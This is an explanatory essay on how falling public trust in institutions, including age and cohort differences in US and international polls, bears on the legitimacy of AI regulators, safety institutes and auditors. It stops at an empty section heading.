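# Falling trust in institutions across generations and the legitimacy of AI oversight bodies

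## What trust and legitimacy mean for a body that oversees AI

An AI oversight body is an organisation that regulates, tests or audits artificial intelligence systems on the public's behalf. Governments and private groups have been creating these bodies while confidence in public institutions is near record lows in the United States and several other democracies. Commentators often describe young adults as the generation that has stopped trusting, and they will live longest with these bodies' decisions. How much low trust matters depends partly on survey evidence and partly on what "trust" and "legitimacy" mean, because a person can trust a body and still refuse to obey it.

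AI oversight bodies come in three kinds, and each depends on a different sort of support. A regulator, such as the European Union's AI Office, enforces binding rules. It needs companies and users to comply even when they would rather not, and enough political support that the next parliament does not close it. An AI safety institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to impose rules. It needs developers to cooperate by handing over models, ministers to keep funding it, and everyone else to believe its results. A third-party auditor is an organisation outside the AI company that checks the company's systems or conduct against a standard. Its influence depends almost entirely on people believing its findings, so an audit changes nothing if customers and the public see the certificate as a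 formality.

### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Institutional trust is a person's expectation that an institution will act competently and in the public's interest. Pollsters usually measure it with one question about trust or confidence. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviews research that divides the grounds for trust into competence, benevolence and integrity, and points out that a person can trust an institution on one of these grounds and distrust it on another. For example, people might trust the competence of a regulator that hires its engineers from the large AI companies but doubt its integrity, and a single survey question would not separate the two judgments.

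Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, a study of World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, warn that trust in technology companies, trust in government regulators and trust in scientific experts are not interchangeable. They suggest that some people may view AI favourably because they expect legitimate institutions to steer it well, while others may do so because they think so little of human institutions that a machine seems preferable. The survey data cannot distinguish between these reasons, so enthusiasm for AI among the young would be poor evidence that they trust AI's overseers.

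An institution is trustworthy if it deserves the expectation. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill finds it curious that public debate dwells on trust and neglects trustworthiness, which is what people need to judge when they decide whom to rely on. Trustworthiness is also much harder to establish than trust. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in the UK, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. These attitudes to whole professions don't help a patient judge a particular doctor, nor do they show that a particular journalist lies. Direct evidence of trustworthiness is scarce, and O'Neill thinks the reason is fundamental. Untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a false claim that anyone can see through fails at once.

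Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate when it has the right to make binding decisions, which covers making rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. In the sociological sense, an institution is legitimate when people widely believe that it has this right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* entry draws much the same distinction and traces a very influential version of the sociological concept to Max Weber.

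Philosophers ask whether a body has the right to decide, while polls can measure only whether people think it has that right, which is perceived legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane observe that people who quarrel over the World Trade Organization are typically disagreeing about the right itself, not about how many people believe in it. A body can have either one without the other. An AI regulator with a clear statute, open hearings and a working appeals court keeps its right to decide even if a false rumour persuades half the country that the industry runs it. A regulator that the industry does run might still be widely seen as legitimate.

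Legitimacy in this strict sense applies most clearly to regulators, because they issue orders. A safety institute that only publishes test results does not rule over anyone, but it begins to if a law makes a company's permission to release a model depend on those results. The same is true of an auditor whose certificate the law requires.

A hypothetical case shows how trust in a regulator can differ from belief in its legitimacy. Suppose a regulator orders recruitment agencies to stop screening job applicants with a certain AI model until its maker fixes a fault. Anna and Ben each own a small agency that relies on the model. Anna would tell a pollster that she has no confidence in the regulator's leaders, whom she considers political appointees who know little about software. But the regulator published its evidence, heard objections from agencies like hers, gave written reasons and allowed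 an appeal, so she reluctantly switches the model off. Ben would tell the pollster that he trusts the regulator a great deal, because he approved of its last three decisions, all of which hurt his larger competitors. But he will lose clients under this order, so he keeps running the model from a personal account.

*Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* (Scharpf, 2007) argues that legitimacy serves to secure voluntary compliance with decisions that people do not welcome. That compliance matters more to a regulator than what people tell a poll. A poll would record Anna as distrusting the regulator and the other person as trusting it, yet Anna is the one who would comply when obeying would hurt and evading would be easy. Research on fair procedure suggests that many people reason as she does.

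Scharpf acknowledges that this is hard to measure. What people say is only loosely connected to what they do, so he puts little weight on opinion polls about trust in institutions. Behaviour is also ambiguous, because someone who obeys may simply fear the fine. He prefers evidence from settings where sanctions are weak or absent, such as falling election turnout, and would also consider rising tax evasion. For an AI regulator, the nearest equivalent might be how many firms comply with an order it cannot check.

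### Two kinds of support, three sources of legitimacy

The terms that political scientist David Easton developed in the 1960s and 1970s describe Anna and Ben well. The lecture slides *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes* describe specific support as approval of the results an institution is currently producing. Diffuse support is general and durable, a "reservoir" that consists of legitimacy (a fit between the system's values and one's own) and trust. Easton also separated the objects of support. People may support the current office-holders, the system of rules and offices, or the political community as a whole. Anna has a low opinion of the office-holders and a high opinion of the rules. Ben's support is specific, and it ends with the first decision that goes against him.

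A long-established court can issue an unpopular judgment and rely on the public goodwill it has built up. A new AI oversight body has had little time to build such goodwill, so it must either treat every early decision as a test of its standing or rely on the standing of the government behind it.

Borrowing legitimacy in this way can hurt the institution that lends it. Scharpf describes the European Union as a government of governments, which makes rules and leaves member states to enforce them on citizens. During the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", EU rules forced national governments to slaughter healthy cattle and to call out the police when protesters tried to stop it. Two national ministers resigned. Germany had committed to destroying 400,000 cows, but killed 80,000 after violent protests and some recovery in the beef market. The EU, which in Scharpf's view had badly mishandled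 the scare, never faced the protesters. The EU's AI Act also leaves much of the enforcement to national authorities, so resentment of a ruling on AI could hurt a national government more than the people who wrote the rule.

Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, another scholar of the EU, have between them named three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens take part and whether those in power respond to them. Output legitimacy depends on the results. Schmidt (2010) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how an institution makes its decisions, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*. In Schmidt's adaptation of Lincoln's phrase, input is government by the people, output is for the people, and throughput is with the people.

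*Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) gives four criteria for good procedure. Accountability means officials explain their actions, answer questions about them, and can be sanctioned for misconduct. Transparency concerns the information they release. Inclusiveness and openness concern which groups outside government can join the discussion. An AI regulator would draw input legitimacy from the elected parliament that wrote its mandate, throughput legitimacy from hearings and published reasons, and output legitimacy from the harm it prevented.

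The three sources of legitimacy do not compensate for one another equally. Scholars commonly assume that good results can make up for a lack of participation, and that citizens who approved a policy will forgive its poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that procedure works differently, because a careful process cannot compensate for bad results or for shutting citizens out, while a bad process can cast doubt on good results. Suppose a safety institute tests a model thoroughly and correctly reports that it is safe. If people then learn that the developer chose the tests, few will care that the conclusion was right.

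This asymmetry limits Anna's patience. Fair procedure persuaded her to accept one decision, but on Schmidt and Wood's account it would not keep persuading her through a long run of decisions that turned out to be foolish. Schmidt and Wood also think procedure matters most where citizens' input is remote and results are hard to determine in the short term. Both conditions hold for a body that oversees AI. Its greatest success would be preventing an accident, but the public would see no evidence of that success, and critics will say the accident was never going to happen.

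The criteria for good procedure can also conflict. Schmidt and Wood reject using them as a checklist, because more transparency may reveal how few groups were heard, and including too many participants of one kind, such as businesses, can make a process worse. AI oversight is especially vulnerable to the second problem because the companies under scrutiny have much of the expertise and nearly all the access to the most advanced models. A regulator that invited whoever had the most to contribute might hear mostly from those companies' employees.

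### Whether more trust is better

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament in London, O'Neill favours more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. O'Neill calls simply increasing trust in institutions, which most public discussion assumes is needed, "a stupid aim". The lecture on auditors gives examples of both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. Professional investors gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents who wrongly distrusted the MMR vaccine left their children exposed to measles. In O'Neill's view, an audit is worth having only if it helps people distinguish the trustworthy from the untrustworthy, and one that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is worse than useless.

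Pippa Norris (2022), in *In Praise of Skepticism*, uses the same idea to classify judgements of institutions as sceptical, cynical or credulous. Sceptical judgements are reasonably accurate predictions of how an institution will behave, based on its past performance and the safeguards against dishonesty. Cynical judgements underrate the institution, and credulous ones overrate it. Norris tested the idea on surveys of more than 650,000 people in over 100 societies across four decades. According to a review of the book, *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), trust in government follows objective measures of its quality in countries where information flows freely, but has no significant connection with them in authoritarian countries.

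The reviewer accepts the main finding but has some doubts about the framework. Partisans judge the same leader's competence very differently, so the evidence for sceptical judgement is itself in dispute. Calling people "credulous" seems unfair when the state controls everything they can read. Weighing evidence about an institution also takes knowledge and interest, which education distributes unequally. This last doubt is serious for AI oversight, where even an educated reader may be unable to tell a good model evaluation from a bad one.

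Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti make the corresponding argument about AI. In *Worthy of Trust?*, the outline of a conference panel, Maggetti and Busuioc (2025) object to research that looks for ways to raise citizens' trust in AI whatever the quality of the systems, which they warn would produce "manufactured trust". Flanders and Nungsari summarise the pair's 2026 article of the same name as a case for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how far its object deserves it. In their summary, this trust rests on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness and takes account of how vulnerable the trusting person is.

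The panel's concern was trust in AI systems, but the reasoning extends to their overseers. Maggetti makes the step directly, drawing on work in public administration which holds that regulators do best when they attract "watchful trust", meaning trust that goes with vigilance. He also sorts the ways in which a person's trust can match or miss the quality of an AI system. With an oversight body in the system's place, the possibilities look like this:

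| | The body deserves trust | The body does not deserve trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People trust it** | Warranted trust: its orders and findings take effect with little policing | Unwarranted trust: its errors, or its capture by industry, go unnoticed |
| **People distrust it** | Unwarranted distrust: they ignore sound warnings | Warranted distrust: they look elsewhere for protection, or press for reform |

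In practice, though, a body that nobody believes cannot do its work. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), excerpted from the BBC's Reith Lectures, begins with Confucius, who said that a ruler needs weapons, food and trust, and should give up the weapons first and the food next. *Artificial intelligence technology, public trust, and effective governance* (2025) similarly treats public trust as necessary for governing new technology. Scharpf's explanation is that when a government cannot count on voluntary compliance, it has to pay for extensive monitoring and punishment, and may end up repressing dissent.

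Trust matters most for the oversight bodies with the least power. A regulator can still fine people who don't believe it, but a safety institute that correctly reports a dangerous model achieves nothing if it convinces no one.

A distrusted body could work on trust directly, through publicity and reassurance, or it could work on being trustworthy and give outsiders the means to check. O'Neill thinks the direct approach cannot succeed, because other people decide whether to give their trust. But the indirect approach has a poor record too. By O'Neill's account, institutions spent twenty or thirty years strengthening accountability while polls generally showed falling trust. In some cases the institutions had failed. In others, the accountability systems produced information that only specialists could use, so even real improvements gave the public no grounds for trust.

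AI evaluations are at least as hard to read as company accounts, so most people will probably have to judge an oversight body by cruder signs, such as who pays for it and whether it has ever ruled against a large company. If so, public trust will only roughly match how trustworthy the body is. When a poll shows trust falling, the public may have become cynical or may have noticed a real problem with the body. Researchers need evidence about the body's conduct, as well as about public opinion, to tell which.

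### Age group, cohort and period

Claims about generations can be ambiguous, because "the young" can mean people at a stage of life or a particular set of people. An age group is everyone at a given stage of life when a survey takes place, such as people aged 18 to 29. A cohort is everyone born in the same span of years, whom researchers follow as they grow older. A period is a span of time in which events affect people of every age, such as a financial crisis or a pandemic. A 25-year-old who distrusts regulators in 2026 may do so because 25-year-olds usually do, because of what people born in 2001 have lived through, or because events in 2026 have lowered trust in regulators among people of all ages. A single poll cannot show which explanation is correct.

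## What repeated polls show about trust in institutions, by age and by country

Several polling organisations have asked Americans the same questions about trust for decades. Their polls show whether trust has fallen overall and how much it differed between young and old people in a given year. Each poll uses a new sample instead of following the same people through life, so separating the effects of age from those of cohort takes further analysis.

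### The long decline in the United States

In 1958 the National Election Study, an academic survey, asked Americans how often they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right, and 73% answered "just about always" or "most of the time". Later pollsters kept the question, and Bell (2025) collected the results in *Public Trust in Government* for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The share giving either answer peaked at 77% in 1964, then fell during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal to about a quarter in 1980. It partly recovered in the mid-1980s and then dropped to 17% in a poll of June 1994. It jumped to 60% in October 2001, just after the September 11 attacks, and fell again with the Iraq War and the financial crisis. In September 2025 it was 17%.

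Americans now under 30 were born after trust reached its 1994 low, so their distrust cannot explain the largest part of this decline. But throughout their adult lives, less than a third of the country has trusted the federal government.

Gallup, another polling organisation, asks about a wider range of institutions. Its interviewers read out a list and ask whether the person has a great deal, quite a lot, some, or very little confidence in each. Gallup counts the top two answers as confidence. The latest results, in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), come from telephone interviews with 1,001 adults. Fourteen of the institutions have been on the list every year since 1993, and Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that average confidence in them is 27%, one point above the record low of 2023. Twelve of the 14 are at or near their lowest points, while banks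 and organised labour are each seven points above theirs.

Gallup's average confidence figure for nine of the institutions goes back to 1979 and has fallen in steps. It dropped steeply in the early 1980s and again in the early 1990s, and partly recovered each time. The drop of the mid-2000s lasted much longer. Confidence rose sharply in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, but that gain was gone by 2022. Confidence in the medical system, for example, rose from 36% in 2019 to 51% in 2020 and is now 28%. Gallup notes that recoveries have rarely reached the previous high, so each slump has tended to end lower than the one before.

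The average also combines institutions with very different trends. Between 1998 and 2026, confidence in organised religion fell from 59% to 33%, and confidence in the presidency from 53% to 27%. Confidence in organised labour was 26% in both years. Confidence in the military was 64% in 1998, 82% in 2003 and 61% in 2026. Confidence in small business, which is not one of the 14 institutions in the average, rose from 57% to 67%. Confidence in banks fell from 53% in 2004 to 21% in 2012, and the financial crisis is the obvious reason. People seem to react to what particular institutions do, at least when a failure is large enough to notice.

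Confidence in large technology companies, which Gallup added to its list in 2020, has fallen from 32% to 20%. The share of Americans with very little or no confidence in them rose from 32% to 41% in the past year, and Gallup recorded no comparable rise for any other institution. An AI regulator would supervise some of these companies. Their unpopularity might make people want a regulator more, but it could also reduce trust in any regulator that seemed close to them.

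### Americans under 30

The best-known evidence about young Americans is the Harvard Youth Poll, which the Institute of Politics at Harvard has run since 2000. For the spring 2026 edition, *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (Harvard IOP, 2026), the institute asked 2,018 people aged 18 to 29 how often they trusted various institutions to do the right thing. Only 15% said they trusted the federal government "all of the time" or "most of the time", compared with 16% for Congress, 19% for the president, 28% for the Supreme Court and 39% for the military. The figure for the federal government was the lowest the poll had recorded, according to *Just 13% of youth feel America is headed in the right direction* (Selker, 2026).

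The other 85% have not necessarily given up on the government. Half of all respondents said they trusted it "some of the time", 30% said "never", and the rest did not answer. "Some of the time" is a reasonable answer about almost any government, and someone who judges institutions by their record, as Norris's sceptics do, might well choose it. The 30% who answered "never" are a better measure of outright rejection. The share answering "never" was much higher for the president, at 45%, and somewhat lower for the Supreme Court and the military, at 24% and 22%.

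The Harvard poll surveys only people under 30, so it cannot show whether older people share these views. Pew asks adults of all ages a similar question, which allows a rough comparison. In September 2025, 17% of Pew's respondents trusted the federal government always or most of the time, and six months later 15% of Harvard's respondents did. The wordings differ slightly and Pew's sample includes people under 30, but a two-point difference gives little support to the idea that young people are unusually distrustful of the federal government.

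Half of Harvard's respondents also agreed that people like them have no say in what the government does, while 20% disagreed. Selker reports that agreement has risen 15 points since 2017. This finding may matter more for a regulator, because it is a complaint about input legitimacy that even a highly competent one could leave unanswered.

Young people's outlook had worsened further by the autumn. Harvard surveyed 2,024 of them between 30 September and 7 October for the next edition of its poll. *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that 9% thought the country was heading in the right direction, down from 13% in the spring and the lowest in the poll's history. Only 34% trusted that the midterm elections would be fair and accurate, about the same as in the spring. Their distrust also extends beyond the state, as 68% called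 the power of large corporations a serious threat to their long-term financial security.

### The age gap, institution by institution

Gallup asks adults of every age the same question, which makes its poll a better test of whether young people trust institutions less. The table below shows the share of each age group that answered "a great deal" or "quite a lot" in the June 2026 poll. The last column is the figure for people aged 55 and over minus the figure for people aged 18 to 34.

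| Confidence in (%) | All adults | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55+ | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The police | 45 | 31 | 39 | 58 | 27 |
| The military | 61 | 45 | 59 | 72 | 27 |
| The presidency | 27 | 14 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| The Supreme Court | 27 | 19 | 27 | 35 | 16 |
| Organised religion | 33 | 26 | 26 | 41 | 15 |
| The medical system | 28 | 20 | 25 | 34 | 14 |
| Banks | 28 | 24 | 24 | 37 | 13 |
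| Small business | 67 | 58 | 69 | 71 | 13 |
| Big business | 17 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 10 |
| Large technology companies | 20 | 16 | 17 | 23 | 7 |
| Newspapers | 17 | 14 | 17 | 18 | 4 |
| Television news | 14 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| The criminal justice system | 17 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Public schools | 27 | 27 | 26 | 28 | 1 |
| Organised labour | 26 | 25 | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| Higher education | 38 | 39 | 38 | 37 | −2 |
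| Congress | 9 | 11 | 14 | 7 | −4 |

Across the 14 institutions in Gallup's average, confidence averages about 21% among the youngest Americans, 25% among the middle group and 32% among the oldest. The age gap is very large for the police and the military, but there is hardly any gap for public schools, organised labour or the criminal justice system. The margin of error is four points for the whole sample and wider for each age group, so the small differences at the bottom of the table, including young people's apparently higher confidence in Congress, could easily be chance.

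For several institutions, the age divide in confidence is closer to 55 than to 35. Americans aged 35 to 54 have just as little confidence in banks and organised religion as those aged 18 to 34, and almost as little in technology companies. For these institutions, the higher trust among Americans over 55 may need explaining more than the lower trust among the young.

Counting only the top two answers can also mislead. The oldest group is 16 points more confident in the Supreme Court than the youngest, but almost the same shares have very little or no confidence in it (40% of the youngest group and 38% of the oldest). Many young people chose "some". For technology companies, the gap in the table is only seven points, but 57% of people aged 18 to 34 have very little or no confidence in them, the highest share of any age group and about twice the 29% of people aged 55 and over.

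Party loyalty accounts for some of the age gap, perhaps a lot of it. In June 2026, with a Republican president in office, Gallup found Republicans far more confident than Democrats in the presidency (by 70 points), the military (46), the police (45), the Supreme Court (40) and organised religion (40). These are also the five institutions with the largest age gaps. Young Americans lean Democratic. In Harvard's spring poll, 43% identified with or leaned towards the Democrats, against 32% for the Republicans. Some of young people's distrust of the police or the presidency must therefore come from their party leanings rather than their age.

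Party does not explain all the differences by age, however. Republicans and Democrats have nearly the same confidence in the medical system, 30% and 26%, but the oldest group is 14 points more confident in it than the youngest, so something about age or generation also affects confidence.

None of these questions measures perceived legitimacy. Verasight, a survey firm, came closer in 2026 when it asked 1,000 Americans whether the Supreme Court should have the right to say what the Constitution means even when most people disagree with its decisions. Among people aged 65 and over, 70% agreed, compared with 60% of those aged 50 to 64, 45% of those aged 30 to 49, and 46% of those aged 18 to 29. Much of the difference is due to more younger people neither agreeing nor disagreeing, but 28% of the youngest group disagreed, twice the share among the oldest.

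That result should worry a new AI regulator more than low confidence does, because a regulator also needs its unpopular decisions to stand. The Court is a special case, since it can overrule elected politicians on fundamental matters and its recent decisions have divided the parties. But if fewer than half of people under 50 will grant that right to a court more than two centuries old, a new AI regulator cannot assume they will grant it a more limited one.

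### Distrusting the government, liking its agencies

Americans view individual agencies much more favourably than they view "the government in Washington". *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,062 adults, taken in the week from 28 September, in which more people had a favourable than an unfavourable view of eight of the 12 agencies. The National Park Service had a 73% favourable rating and the National Weather Service 72%. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the tax authority (IRS) were the least popular.

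People can have a favorable opinion of an agency without trusting it, and they may like the Park Service because they like parks. Even so, the contrast with Pew's 17% is large, and people who tell a pollster that they rarely trust the federal government evidently do not mean every part of it.

The ranking offers some hints about AI oversight. Much like an AI safety institute, the Weather Service issues forecasts and warnings but has no power over the people who hear them. Anyone can check its forecasts the next day, but a safety institute's are harder to check. The two agencies at the bottom collect taxes and deport people. A regulator that mostly fined companies would not closely resemble the Weather Service or those two agencies. The nearest comparison on Pew's list may be the Federal Reserve, an unelected body that makes technical decisions with large effects. Of those surveyed, 48% viewed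 it favourably, 29% unfavourably, and 22% were not sure.

### Trends in other democracies

The same distinction between politicians and the bodies that apply rules appears in other countries. University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025) summarises the most comprehensive study of political trust so far, by a team under Viktor Valgarðsson. The team combined 3,377 surveys from 143 countries between 1958 and 2019, with more than five million respondents. The surveys used different answer scales, so the team first sorted every answer into trust or lack of trust. They then estimated the underlying trend for each institution in each country, using only the democracies for regional and global trends.

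Repeated polls have tracked trust in two groups of institutions. Representative institutions are elected or party bodies (parliaments, governments and political parties). Implementing institutions are unelected bodies that apply rules (the civil service, the legal system and the police). Across the world's democracies, trust in parliament fell by about nine percentage points between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police rose by about 13 points and trust in the civil service by about five. Trust in the legal system showed no clear trend.

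Researchers had disagreed for years about whether political trust was falling. Norris, for example, described trust as rising and falling without any lasting direction. Valgarðsson's team argues that much of the dispute arose because scholars studied different institutions, countries and periods. Their own result is consistent with part of Norris's view, since trust in parliament declined in 36 democracies and rose in six, while many others showed no clear trend. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because another statistical method applied to the same surveys gave a fall of 18 points, about twice as large.

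Trust in representative institutions rose in Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Ecuador and New Zealand. In Latin America it grew until about 2014 and then fell quickly. In the UK, trust in parliament and government declined gradually, apart from a small recovery around the Brexit referendum. British trust in the police and the legal system declined until the 2008 financial crisis and has risen since. These trends cover adults of all ages, so they do not show whether the age gaps in Gallup's American figures exist elsewhere.

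An AI regulator would be an implementing institution, whose unelected staff would apply rules written by a parliament. The study therefore gives some reason to think that such a body could win trust in a country that distrusts its politicians, and that being unelected might even help. Valgarðsson's team worries that a public that trusts officials more than elected representatives may let an authoritarian leader use those officials as he likes.

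An AI regulator should not expect to do as well as the police, though. Within a country, trust in the police rose and fell almost independently of trust in parliament and government, while trust in the civil service was more closely tied to trust in politicians. An AI regulator is more like a civil service department than a police force, because ministers often choose its leaders and most people never meet its staff. If the public loses faith in the government, it will probably lose some trust in the regulator too.

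The United States also fits the global pattern badly. Gallup's figures for three American institutions that apply the law all fell, and much of the fall came after the international data end:

| Confidence among US adults (%) | 1998 | 2019 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The police | 58 | 53 | 45 |
| The Supreme Court | 50 | 38 | 27 |
| The criminal justice system | 24 | 24 | 17 |

*Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in each of the three branches of the US government, including the judiciary, hit a record low in autumn 2026 on a separate Gallup question. An American reading the international study in 2019 might have concluded that courts and police were fairly safe from the decline, but that now looks too hopeful. The study cannot show whether implementing institutions in other democracies have lost trust in the same way since the pandemic.

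### Wording, guesses and the party in power

In 2025, Pew found that 17% of Americans trusted the federal government, while a Fox News poll found 32%, according to The Daily Beast. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* reports 38% for domestic problems and 45% for international ones. The 28-point gap between Pew's figure and Gallup's higher one comes from different questions rather than a change in public opinion. Pew asks how often people trust the government, while Gallup asks how much they trust it to handle a type of problem and counts "a fair amount" as trust.

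The answer options can matter as much as the question. In the same year, 49% of Americans told Gallup that they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the judicial branch, but only 27% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Supreme Court. Some people may rate the lower courts more highly. Many who would say "a fair amount" on one scale probably also say "some" on the other, and Gallup counts only "a fair amount" as a positive answer.

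A single percentage therefore means little without its question, and an AI regulator's 40% in one poll can't be meaningfully compared with a court's 27% in another. Comparisons within a series are safer, although a change in method can disrupt them, such as Pew's switch from telephone to online interviews in 2020. The recent American decline appears across differently worded questions. The Fox News figure fell to 25% in June 2026, the lowest in that poll's history, and Gallup's measures of trust in government on domestic and international problems hit record lows in October.

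Polls also collect answers from people who have no opinion. When Harvard's spring poll asked young people about fair elections, 21% chose "don't know". The Harvard question about trust in institutions didn't offer that option, so people who had never thought about it had to pick an answer or skip the question. The easiest answer to pick was "some of the time". In Pew's survey of agencies, 24% were not sure what they thought of the State Department, one of the oldest parts of the US government. The share would surely be higher for an AI safety institute that most people have never heard of.

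These missing opinions can make trust seem to change when it hasn't. *Trust in government remains low*, by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group that studies the US government, compares surveys taken before and after the change of president in January 2025. The share of independents who said they distrusted the federal government fell from 67% to 48%, but the share who trusted it barely moved, from 19% to 20%. The share who said they didn't know or couldn't answer rose from 1% to 16%, which accounts for most of the fall in distrust.

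The largest swings in trust follow changes in which party holds the presidency. In May 2024, under President Biden, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the federal government on Pew's question. By September 2025, under President Trump, the figures were 9% and 26%. Pew's overall figure fell only from 22% to 17% because the two changes partly cancelled out. Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low* reports a similar pattern. In 2025, Democrats' average confidence fell by five points and Republicans' rose by nine, while the national average stayed at 28%. Bell notes that since the 1970s, members of the president's party have consistently trusted the government more than their opponents have.

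Age gaps measured under a single president need careful interpretation, because young people lean Democratic. Harvard's record low of 15% and Gallup's wide gaps on the presidency and the police may partly reflect who was in the White House in 2026. Under a Democratic president, some of those gaps might narrow, and the one on the presidency might reverse. But party does not explain all of the latest fall. In the Fox News poll of June 2026, 63% of Republicans said they did not trust the federal government, up from 48% a year earlier, although their own party's president was in office both times.

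## Whether the decline is generational

If young Americans' distrust is generational, they will keep it as they age, and an AI regulator will face a more sceptical public with every decade. If it comes from being young, most of them will grow out of it. If recent events caused it, better government might undo it within a few years. A single poll cannot separate these explanations, because everyone of the same age in it was born at about the same time.

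### Why decades of polls leave the question open

Repeated polls can't fully separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year, because age always equals survey year minus birth year. Researchers call this the identification problem. With fifty years of polls, a researcher can compare people born in 1960 with people born in 1980 when each group was 20 and 40. But the two cohorts reached those ages in different years, so a difference between them might come from the times they were living in. Following one cohort through life doesn't solve the problem either, because its age and the survey year increase together. Surveying more people doesn't help, since no one of the three can change while the other two stay fixed.

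A hypothetical example shows how much can remain open about whether the decline is generational. Suppose that confidence in the government among 20-year-olds is 80% in 1980, 75% in 2000 and 70% in 2020, and that each cohort's confidence falls by 10 percentage points every 20 years.

| Born in | 1980 poll | 2000 poll | 2020 poll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 80% (age 20) | 70% (age 40) | 60% (age 60) |
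| 1980 | | 75% (age 20) | 65% (age 40) |
| 2000 | | | 70% (age 20) |

Each cohort starts adult life less confident than the one before, which looks like generational decline. But the 2020 poll, taken alone, shows that the young trust the government more than the old do.

At least three accounts fit every number in the table. The effects below are in points per 20 years. The last column gives each account's forecast for 2040 if events stop pushing confidence down after 2020.

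| Account | Age effect | Period effect | Cohort effect | 2040 forecast at ages 20, 40 and 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad events, partly offset by more trusting generations | 0 | −10 | +5 | 75%, 70%, 65% |
| Disillusion with age, plus less trusting generations | −10 | 0 | −5 | 65%, 60%, 55% |
| Disillusion with age, plus bad events | −5 | −5 | 0 | 70%, 65%, 60% |

Confidence among people born in 1980 was 65% in 2020, compared with 80% among 20-year-olds in 1980. The first group was 20 years older, born 20 years later and surveyed 40 years later, and at least three explanations fit the 15-point difference exactly. Bad events over those 40 years could have lowered confidence by 20 points, while being born later raised it by 5. Ageing could have lowered it by 10 points and being born later by another 5, with no effect from events. Or ageing could have lowered it by 5 points and events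 by 10, with no difference between generations. Whatever other period effect an analyst assumed, some pair of age and cohort effects would fit too.

If events go on as before, all three accounts forecast the same figures for 2040 (65%, 60% and 55%), so more polls would not show which one is right. The forecasts differ only once the pressure from events stops, and the difference matters a good deal to a new AI regulator. If bad events had caused the decline, confidence would recover as more trusting cohorts grew up. If less trusting generations were part of the cause, each new group of 20-year-olds would be more doubtful than the last, however well the government had behaved, and the regulator would have to win them over. If only ageing and events were at work, each new cohort would start out as confident as the last, and the regulator would have to keep people's confidence as they got older.

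### What the figures do establish

Some conclusions need no extra assumption. Fosse (2023), in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, works them out from the usual equation, in which an answer Y depends on age A, survey year (period) P and birth year (cohort) C:

Y = μ + αA + πP + γC

Here μ is a constant, and α, π and γ are the effects of age, period and cohort. Since P equals A + C, the equation can take another form:

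Y = μ + (α + π)A + (γ + π)C

Survey data are enough to estimate both sums. The sum α + π is the change within a cohort as its members grow older, which is −10 in the invented example. The sum γ + π is the change from one cohort to the next at the same age, which is −5. All three accounts share these figures and differ only in how they divide them. A single poll is enough to estimate only the age effect minus the cohort effect.

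Fosse applies the method to trust in other people, using answers that 41,126 Americans gave between 1972 and 2018. The estimated share who said that most people can be trusted fell from 38% in the early 1970s to 20% in the late 2010s among those aged 18 to 22, but only from 49% to 41% among those aged 83 and over. The drop was steepest across cohorts born after the Second World War. This is solid evidence that young adults trust other people less than young adults used to, but the data don't cover trust in institutions. The figure for each age also combines the effect of being born later with the effect of living in a different decade.

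Only steady, straight-line trends cannot be divided among the effects of ageing, generational replacement and events that affect all ages. Researchers can attribute bends and jumps to events, because ageing and generational replacement are both slow. Americans' confidence in banks, for example, collapsed too quickly around the 2008 financial crisis for either to explain it. Researchers disagree about the cause of the slow decline underlying such episodes.

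*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, a review of the methods, finds little agreement on how to handle this, despite hundreds and perhaps thousands of articles. One approach it discusses is to calculate bounds instead of exact answers. In the invented example, if an analyst assumes only that neither ageing nor events raised confidence, the cohort effect must lie between −5 and +5, so younger generations could be either more or less trusting. If the analyst also assumes that ageing lowers confidence by at most 3 points per 20 years, the cohort effect must lie between +2 and +5. The answer therefore depends on an assumption about ageing that analysts cannot test with the polls.

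### Attempts to divide up the American decline

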